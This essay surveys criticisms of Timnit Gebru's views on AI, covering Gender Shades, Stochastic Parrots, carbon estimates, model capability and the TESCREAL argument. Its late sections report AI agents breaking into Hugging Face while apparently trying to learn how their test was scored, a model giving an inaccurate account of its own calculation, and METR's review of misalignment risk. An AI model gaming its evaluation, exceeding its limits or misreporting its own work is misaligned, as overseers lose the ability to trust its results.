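# Criticisms of Timnit Gebru's arguments and conduct, and her replies

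## Who Timnit Gebru is and what she argues about AI

Timnit Gebru (born 1983) is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence harms people. She is one of the best-known critics of the companies that build it. She also criticises people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity, because she thinks their warnings help those companies more than they restrain them. Her opponents say that she understates what current systems can do, dismisses the possibility of catastrophe, attacks motives instead of answering arguments, and treats people harshly online. Much of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They are used in chatbots and in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

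### From circuits to computer vision

Gebru comes from an Eritrean family. She fled Ethiopia at 15, during its war with Eritrea, and eventually obtained asylum in the United States. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford and worked at Apple on audio circuitry and on signal processing for the first iPad. She then moved to computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2017 under Fei-Fei Li. Her research there used Google Street View to show that the cars in a neighbourhood reveal things about its residents, including their income, race and voting habits.

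Gebru counted six Black people, including herself, among about 8,500 attendees at the field's main conference in 2016. She and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI, a group that works to bring more Black researchers into the field.

"Datasheets for Datasets" proposes that whoever releases a dataset should document how they gathered and labelled it. Around 2023, on Ethan Zuckerman's podcast Reimagining the Internet, Gebru traced her proposal to practices she knew as an electrical engineer. "Model cards", which she proposed with Margaret Mitchell and others, similarly document how finished models were tested.

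### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the paper on Gebru's best-known experiment, tested three commercial products that label a photographed face "male" or "female". Joy Buolamwini, the first author, was at the MIT Media Lab. Gebru joined Microsoft Research in the summer of 2017, a few months after the tests, and co-wrote the paper there.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test set, because existing ones contained mostly lighter-skinned people. They made up 79.6% of the subjects in the US government's IJB-A and 86.2% in another set, Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on them with little effect on its overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because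 many women sit in their parliaments and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and counted the mistakes.

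| Wrong labels, as a share of each group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the people in the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A company could still have quoted the bottom row and called its product ready for sale.

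Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the count on the South African portraits alone, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and this difference might have explained the result. The South African portraits were consistent in quality and included both skin groups (91 lighter, 346 darker). The pattern held in this subset, where Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other errors. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the products' training data.

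Gender Shades tested software that sorts faces by sex, which is a different task from working out whose face it is. Many people still cite it as work on facial recognition, and Zuckerman introduced it that way on his podcast. Buolamwini and Gebru left for later research the question of whether the same gaps appear elsewhere in computer vision. The error rates are for products on sale in 2017.

Gebru continued to break down average scores and ask who was missing from the data. When Zuckerman asked how the study applied to language models, she called it "exactly the same issue" in text. Even a very large collection of internet text is not necessarily diverse, because it over-represents people who have internet access and write online.

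### After Google

Gebru moved to Google in 2018 and co-led its Ethical AI team with Mitchell until December 2020, when the company ended her employment in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. On 2 December 2021, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders, describes DAIR as a "community-rooted" institute meant to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research. Her approach also changed. "I can't be spending all of my time just trying to reform other people," she told Fortune (2022), saying she wanted to think about what to build.

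Gebru wants to build small AI systems. *Timnit Gebru*, DAIR's page on her work, contrasts task-specific models made by local organisations with the industry's "one giant model for everything". Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that makes tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own small computing cluster. Other DAIR projects document the conditions of data workers, who label examples and filter violent or abusive material for AI products.

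On 30 September 2026 she received a Right Livelihood Award, an annual prize often called the "Alternative Nobel". Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) credits her with "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". Her memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due from Simon & Schuster in the United States on 16 February 2027 and from Verso in Britain on 2 March. It seems to be the book that Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru’s AI Clarion Call* (2024) announced under another title for the autumn of 2026. Any replies to her critics in the memoir can't be cited until it is published.

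### AI ethics and AI safety

Gebru belongs to a research tradition called AI ethics, which studies harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Another tradition, AI safety, began with the worry that advanced AI could escape human control. The labels are unhelpful, because both groups want AI to be ethical and safe. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that the emphasis on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Catastrophe here usually means an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future.

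Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the two traditions also explain failure differently. Safety researchers tend to see a system pursuing a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see a product that carries old inequalities into new decisions, and ask whose objective it was.

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. Yudkowsky is also the central figure among the rationalists, a community around the web forum LessWrong that focuses on better reasoning and the risk from AI. Effective altruism (EA), a separate but overlapping movement, tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and has supplied much of the funding for AI safety.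 Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. If that is right, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh a great deal of present suffering, because so many future lives depend on it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism with four older futurist movements under the acronym TESCREAL.

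Roytburg and Miller estimated how divided AI ethics and AI safety researchers are by taking 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorting them by vocabulary, and looking at who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. The published percentages are consistent only if every collaborator counts as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller must have left these mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned them to whichever side they leaned towards. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also reports significant and largely unappreciated overlap in the risks that concern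 the two communities and the remedies they propose.

They also share an opponent. In the summer of 2026, Democracy Now!, a US news programme, reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI firms had asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. The camps differ mostly in their priorities. The ethics side complains that concern with speculative disasters takes talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". The other side complains that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can implement.

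### Her three claims

Gebru goes further than the distraction argument. She holds that today's models are unreliable and badly scoped, that talk of extinction benefits the people who build them, and that the companies should be held accountable under existing law.

Gebru's complaint about scope is about the range of jobs a system is meant to do. On Reimagining the Internet, she recalled that engineers once used language models as components of larger systems that did a specific task. In her telling, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) changed that. AGI is a hoped-for system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, though the term has no agreed definition. Gebru said she does not know what AGI is, and that it sounds like an attempt to build an all-knowing god. She doubts that anyone would have built ever larger language models without the goal of AGI.

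Her complaint about reliability is partly that outsiders cannot check whether a model was tested on questions it had not seen, as a fair test requires, when a company keeps its training data secret. She also argues that the models string words together by probability without understanding them, and she still recommends the phrase "stochastic parrot" for such systems. Her view has not softened much since the podcast, which dates from ChatGPT's early period. In 2026, in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and again named testing on training data as a basic failing.

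She said talk of extinction helps AI companies in two ways. It distracts legislators, who then discuss an imaginary machine instead of underpaid workers, data taken without permission, or the secrecy around training. It also works as advertising, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. She mentioned a doctor who assumed that a chatbot's diagnoses must be accurate.

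In October 2026 she made a stronger charge. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent", and that the result was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Much of the later argument about motives depends on whether she can show that companies issue warnings in order to benefit from them, or only that they do benefit.

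The legal claim follows from her view that AI companies are ordinary companies. She told Zuckerman that the United States already has bodies that know how to regulate corporations, and named the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. She thought some AI marketing would count as deceptive. As she remembered it, OpenAI's documentation said a model understood language without specifying which languages, though the model did not work at all in Tigrinya, her mother's language. She thought a new agency for existential risk would draw attention away from enforcement that could begin at once. She has the same objection to "self-policing". Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies had signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House two days before her October interview.

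Gebru told Zuckerman that some machine learning systems should not exist, but she said speech transcription, spell checkers and machine translation could help people, depending on who builds them and how.

### Who her critics are

A person can reject one of her three claims and accept the others. An unreliable system might still be dangerous, a warning that suits a company might still be true, and someone can want the Federal Trade Commission to act and also want new laws. Her critics differ a good deal in which claims they reject.

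Machine-learning researchers mostly dispute her account of what the models can do, and some are as doubtful as she is that AI will cause human extinction. Effective altruists and rationalists object to how she describes them. They often accuse her of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of its origin or who holds it. Left-wing futurists share much of her hostility to corporate power, but they think hopes for radical technology can be left-wing and resent being grouped with Silicon Valley billionaires. Various commentators say little about the theory and complain about how she argues, particularly on social media.

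## What language models can do and whether they could be catastrophic

Gebru published her doubts about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), nearly two years before ChatGPT was released. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru were joint first authors. The others were Angelina McMillan-Major, also at Washington, and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" after Google demanded that its employees withdraw the paper or take their names off it. In her slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson with the work.

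### Cost, data and meaning

Most of the paper is about subjects other than the parrot metaphor. It begins with the environmental harm from training language models. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the harm from training ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

Bender and colleagues also criticize how training data is collected. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links that people had posted on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can skew it further. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so lost pages that gay and transgender people had written about themselves. Bender and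 colleagues also warn of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is too large to document afterwards. They recommend collecting only as much text as the project has the budget to document.

A separate claim, that language models have no access to meaning, comes mainly from Bender. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two people, stranded on different islands, who chat through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks what to do with some sticks, it can't help because it has no experience of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller argue that a language model is in the same position, since its training data contains the forms of language without the things they refer to. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) likewise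 describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, with no reference to meaning.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that readers supply the meaning that a language model's text lacks. It cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

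Gebru put her name to all of these claims, but not to everything Bender has said since. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender told a college audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies, and Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to saying that a chatbot makes mistakes. Gebru also dislikes treating everything called AI as one machine, but a critic who attributes the "just by chance" claim to her would need to show that she has made it too.

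### Is size the problem?

The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Within weeks, Yoav Goldberg, a natural language processing researcher, replied in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that this was the wrong question. He endorsed most of the paper's content but argued that small models can also be wasteful, biased and opaque, so a campaign against size would leave people thinking that small models are safe.

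Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset isn't automatically diverse or good, not that it is too big. He is right about most of the paper, but he overstated his case when he wrote that none of its concerns is really about model size. Bender and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more prone to leak personal information from their training data. The documentation argument is also about size, because it gives a reason to stop collecting data.

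Goldberg's other objection was political. He read the paper as demanding models that reflect the world as its authors want it to be, and said that a model of how people really use language is at least as legitimate. For instance, a model that has never seen a slur can't recognise abuse. Readers commenting on his text objected that the passage describes what may go wrong if someone puts a model's output in front of the public, not what a model may contain. Goldberg added a note accepting that people could read it that way. I think the readers have the stronger case, because the paper's complaint about the 400 banned words is hard to reconcile with a wish to delete slurs. Still, the paper clearly takes sides on whose views count as "hegemonic", and doesn't address the views of people who would draw the line elsewhere.

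### The 284 tonnes

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited an incorrect estimate, by Emma Strubell and others, that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It compared this with the 5 tonnes that an average person emits in a year, which would make the procedure equal to about 57 years of one person's emissions.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower than the estimate by Strubell's team. That estimate assumed ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre, while Google had used its own, more efficient hardware. Strubell's team had also overestimated the computation, because Google ran the procedure on small trial versions of the model.

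The 284-tonne figure also has a second problem, which matters more for how people have used it: it was for a neural architecture search, not a single training run. In such a search, a program tries many designs to find a better one, which engineers can then reuse for years. Patterson and colleagues calculate that training the standard translation model once, on ordinary chips in an average data centre, emits 0.136 tonnes, about a ninth of one passenger's share of a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

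The same researchers worked out the emissions for five much larger models. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 600 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 179 | 59 |

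The table is good evidence for Goldberg. GShard has more than 200 times as many parameters as Meena, but training it produced less than a twentieth of the emissions because it uses only a small share of its parameters for each word. But the table also shows that training a large language model could emit hundreds of tonnes, as training GPT-3 emitted almost twice the discredited figure.

The correction shows that the number was wrong and that there is no simple link between a model's parameters and its pollution. It doesn't settle who is harmed and who benefits. It also supports the call for disclosure, because the nine people who made it, seven of whom worked at Google, acknowledge that the necessary details are rarely public and hard to recover afterwards. They also note that most companies spend more energy on running models than on training them, a possibility that Bender and colleagues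 had raised.

A year later, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reported a 65-fold saving from better designs, chips and data centres within two years. A saving per model lowers the total footprint only if companies don't offset it with bigger models and more users. Gebru still raises the subject, and Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast interview from November, reports her view that the industry's data centres aren't really necessary.

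### Are the models parrots?

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post, argues that the phrase "stochastic parrots" covers several claims, so nobody finishes refuting them. That seems right, and some of the claims have held up better than others.

Two mathematical results from 2026 bear on the idea that a model only recombines text it has seen. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except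 that the determinant has some minus signs. Computers find the determinant quickly even for large grids, but the proofs establish that no comparably short recipe of additions and multiplications exists for the permanent, as people had suspected since the late 1970s.

Gebru's usual complaint about AI testing, that companies test models on questions from the training data, doesn't apply to these results, because the answers weren't in anyone's data. Chance doesn't explain the results either, so "haphazardly" is the wrong word for how they were produced. A long proof fails if one step fails, and both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

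The parrot description has become less accurate partly because training has changed. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper points out that the label described models that developers had trained only to predict internet text. Developers now add further stages that reward a model for following instructions and getting answers right.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also denies that a language model's text rests on "any model of the world", arguing that the training data contained nothing from which the machine could have formed one. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this kind of inference in 2022 by training a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

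Anthropic's researchers did something similar with a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced an intermediate step representing "Texas" before the answer, Austin. When they replaced that step with "California", the answer changed to Sacramento. When the model wrote rhyming verse, candidate rhymes were active before it began the line that would end in one of them. When asked how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the one, although its internal calculation had worked quite differently. The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

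None of this has to change Bender's mind. She and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and a map of an Othello board isn't an intention to communicate. On that definition, a model could prove every open conjecture in mathematics and still understand nothing. But the definition then no longer predicts what models will fail at. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that had learned language only from text couldn't help someone facing a bear, yet current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. The parrot metaphor is therefore out of date as an account of what models can do. It holds up better as a reminder, which Bender and colleagues also stressed, that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person being accountable for whether it is true.

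### "Faulty, unreliable systems"

In 2026 Gebru has talked more about engineering than about meaning. She told Democracy Now! in October that people should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". The mathematical results don't refute this, because a laboratory using a checker like Lean can let a model fail a thousand times and keep the one attempt that works. No such checker exists for a diagnosis or a translation into Tigrinya, and a patient sees only one answer.

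She adds that nobody can establish how reliable a product is without knowing what it is for. *Gender Shades* could count errors because the companies had stated a task. A model meant to do everything has no defined list of uses, so no set of tests could cover it. The 2021 paper ends with a call for "target tasks grounded in use cases sufficiently concrete" for the people affected to take part in the design.

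This is her strongest argument about current models, though it proves less than she wants. The three products in *Gender Shades* had a defined task and still failed at it, although the definition made it possible to count the failures. A hospital can also define a task for a general model when it buys one, then test the model on its own records. Whether small specialised systems work better has to be tested by experiment, and the evidence that Bender and colleagues cite is mixed. In one study, a model trained on 104 languages beat single-language models on several grammatical tasks in four languages with little text, when each had comparable data. In a survey of 29 tasks, models built for one language generally did better.

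### Who has to prove what

Gebru's main argument about catastrophe is that the burden of proof falls on the people making extraordinary claims, not on her. She told Duran that when she tells journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows, and she replies that she isn't the person they should be asking.

That is fair against anyone who says that superintelligence is about to arrive, or that it will probably kill everyone. It is weaker against someone who says only that companies are building systems they can't show to be safe. Gebru's own comparison supports that more modest claim. Moskovitz (2026), a reader posting on the social network Mastodon, quotes her September interview with the magazine WIRED: "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge falls, she said, people ask who built it so flimsily, and builders need permits. But to get a permit, a builder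 has to show that the bridge will stand, without the neighbours first having to prove that it will fall.

Gebru also told Duran about an exchange with Elon Musk in 2015. She asked him why he worried about AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. In her account, he replied that climate change won't kill every human and AI can. They seem to have meant different things by "existential risk". If the term is used strictly, to mean a risk of extinction or permanent ruin, Musk's distinction makes sense, since a disaster can kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone. But saying that AI can kill everyone doesn't establish how likely that is. A small chance of extinction doesn't automatically outweigh near-certain mass suffering unless one accepts something like longtermism, and Gebru doesn't.

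Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind today's AI, give better answers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. He told CNN that month that the concerns of Gebru and other critics who had left the company "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines more intelligent than people taking over. This ranks the dangers without showing that the one he fears is real. He usually argues that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. That argument assumes machines will become more intelligent than people, which Gebru doubts.

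Bengio responds to her argument more directly in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He starts by observing that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than people behave as its developers intend. Nobody knows when such a system will exist either, and he thinks this uncertainty is a reason to prepare. He also rejects the choice between present and future harms, and wants work on both. However, people can invoke precaution for any disaster they can imagine. Evidence that the first steps towards an AI catastrophe can happen would distinguish it from the others.

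### What the evidence shows so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

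That aim is petty, and the system is far from a machine god. But the event fits what safety researchers had described for years, in which a system given one objective breaks a limit its makers thought they had set. Gebru could also fairly blame the event on a defective product from a careless company.

In October, METR published its other report, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their makers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

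Gebru is closer to METR on the danger today than her rhetoric suggests. But METR's reassurance depends on a limit that every large AI company is trying to remove. Her dismissal of extinction as a fantasy depends on the same limit, as does much of her charge that companies falsely advertise their models as superintelligent. If models keep improving as they did in 2026, these conclusions will get weaker each year.

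Much of the rest of Gebru's case doesn't depend on language models being weak. Biased data, undocumented data and the unequal burden of energy use matter however capable a system is, and liability matters more if it is capable. The headline of 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with her in the Chinese outlet The Paper, warns against letting a company use "the model got out of control" to excuse itself from responsibility, which someone who expects catastrophe could also accept.

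The bridge comparison leaves out that the July agents tried to find out how they would be graded. A bridge doesn't do this, so a test result means more for a bridge than for a model that might be trying to game the test. Courts also award damages only after the harm, which is no use if the harm is extinction, while permits are required beforehand. But the existing law that Gebru wants enforced mostly applies after the harm, and a permit system for AI would probably need the sort of new legislation or new agency that she has called a distraction.

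## Motives, money and the TESCREAL argument

Gebru distrusts calls for a new AI agency partly because of who makes them. She believes the people who warn of extinction and the people who build the most powerful models belong to one movement and rely on the same donors. She and Torres made that case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday.

### From eugenics to AGI

The acronym began as a way to save space. Torres said at an online event in July 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that listing everyone's affiliations had made their draft unmanageable. Bostrom alone had taken part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and run an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Gebru said she had wanted to write about eugenics and AGI, and was surprised to find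 the link was "direct".

Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The argument starts with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. From 1909 until 1979, California sterilised people it judged unfit. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave replaced selective breeding with technologies, such as genetic engineering, that might improve people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

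Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* is a sympathetic guide to the paper. It dates the seven movements and lists their main figures, some of whom appear in this report.

| Movement | Start | Central idea | Some of the people listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (word), late 1980s (movement) | Use technology to become smarter, longer-lived and eventually "posthuman" | Huxley, Bostrom, Max More |
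| Extropianism | 1988 | A libertarian transhumanism, with no natural limit to growth or lifespan | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon cause a break in human history | Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | Posthumans should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | 2009 | Train people to reason better | Yudkowsky, Jaan Tallinn |
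| Effective altruism | 2011 | Do the most good, by calculation | William MacAskill, Bostrom |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Give great weight to the far future | MacAskill, Bostrom, Musk |

The guide lists Bostrom under four of the seven movements and Yudkowsky under three. Goertzel is the only person listed under cosmism, and he matters to the argument because he co-edited the first book on AGI, in 2007. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had not known what cosmism was until she read the book.

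Gebru and Torres then trace the same people's role in funding and founding AI companies. DeepMind's founders won the investor Peter Thiel's backing after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel also gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to found OpenAI, which was supposed to be safer. Former OpenAI staff who wanted something safer still founded Anthropic, so each attempt to create a safer company added another competitor.

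Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't hold TESCREAL views, but argue that these ideologies still drive the race to build it. They end by arguing, as Gebru usually does, for well-scoped systems, and add that the word "safety" helps companies avoid blame for present harm.

The history is sound for the ideologies at the top of the table and weaker for those towards the bottom. Huxley was a eugenicist, and modern transhumanists did adopt his term. But effective altruism has another origin. *Against TESCREALISM*, a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, traces it to MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and even Globaia's guide says that the movement began with global poverty. Torres points out that Singer once defended infanticide for some disabled babies. That may be a reason to reject Singer's ethics, but it doesn't show that projects such as buying malaria nets derive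 from Galton's eugenics.

The claims about shared people and institutions are sociological, and the evidence for them is good, though it mostly concerns leaders and donors. The evidence of prejudice has the same limit. It includes messages from 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring scheme that took points away from a candidate with an average IQ. These examples are ugly, but they don't show how common such attitudes are among thousands of members, which a survey could measure.

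Whether choosing a cleverer embryo is wrong in the same way as forced sterilisation is a value judgement. Torres argues that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. Someone who thinks coercion was the main wrong in California's sterilisations will want evidence that this happens before accepting the comparison.

The case for well-scoped systems rests on engineering rather than this history, so the First Monday paper's advice to engineers would still hold without the discussion of Galton. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues against AGI as a goal on the ground that it has mired the field in controversy.

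### One creed or several?

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, criticized the acronym from the left in 2023. They agree with some of the criticism of these philosophies and of the billionaires who like them. But they say that Gebru and Torres have built a conspiracy theory about a toxic bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley cabal, and have ignored each philosophy's progressive wing. They think this discourages the left from having its own ideas about future technology. They were still making this case in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

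"Conspiracy" is the wrong word for what Gebru and Torres describe, because they rely on manifestos, conference line-ups and grants that anyone can look up. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that the investor Marc Andreessen's Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList". The complaint that the argument leaves out left-wing transhumanists is stronger. If a socialist can be a transhumanist, transhumanism doesn't by itself explain why AI companies behave as they do, and ordinary commercial motives may explain more of it.

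Ozy Brennan makes a more careful objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that Wikipedia describes as affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Brennan concedes that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, yet both assume that AI will determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice at once. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a creed, as if anyone who held one of the ideas held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

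Brennan says in a footnote that the essay is mostly about Torres, and much of it answers things Torres wrote alone. For instance, Brennan responds to Torres's call for humanity to slow or halt technological innovation by saying that premature babies depend on technology to survive. This argument doesn't apply to Gebru, whose institute supports technology for small languages.

The charge about a single creed does apply to her, though, because of how she talks. At the Truthdig event she called the bundle "a secular religion", said that rationalists want to "act like robots", and justified the single acronym by saying that its members "all go to the same conferences". The paper's caveat that not everyone subscribes is hard to find in these remarks. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile commentary, accuses her of describing men who spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with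 building it. That description is unfair to the Yudkowsky of today, but less unfair to Bostrom, who wrote that the default outcome of a misaligned AGI is doom and that people should still build an aligned one.

*Against TESCREALISM* criticizes the form of the argument, saying that anyone can discredit anything by grouping it with bad things. A monarchist, for example, could invent the term "Demotism" for rule in the name of the people, group democracy with fascism and communism under it, and then blame democracy for the victims of the other two. The post responds to a Twitter thread by Torres and an article by the writer Dave Troy, not to the later paper.

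This works against an arbitrary set, but Brennan's concession and the repeated names in the table show that the TESCREAL set isn't arbitrary. Even so, a real connection between two movements doesn't make one guilty of the other's faults. One can be right where the other is wrong, even if they share a founder, a donor and a building.

### When motives matter

Galton also developed statistical correlation, which researchers routinely use, including those who look for racial bias in software. Rejecting their results because of Galton's politics would be the genetic fallacy.

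Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the genetic fallacy when they ask why people want AGI, because origins are relevant to that question. Some of their readers go further. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes ethics researchers who think the influence of these ideologies undermines the intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on Gebru and Torres to connect AI safety's roots with second-wave eugenics. But whether a model will resist being switched off doesn't depend on who first worried about it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a forum post, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres and traces their rhetoric to twentieth-century arguments about Christian millenarianism, but that origin, if correct, doesn't refute them either.

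A speaker's motives matter much more when readers have to take a claim on trust than when the evidence is public. Anthropic's statement that its models pose a low risk, for example, deserves less weight than METR's outside review of that statement, because Anthropic sells the models.

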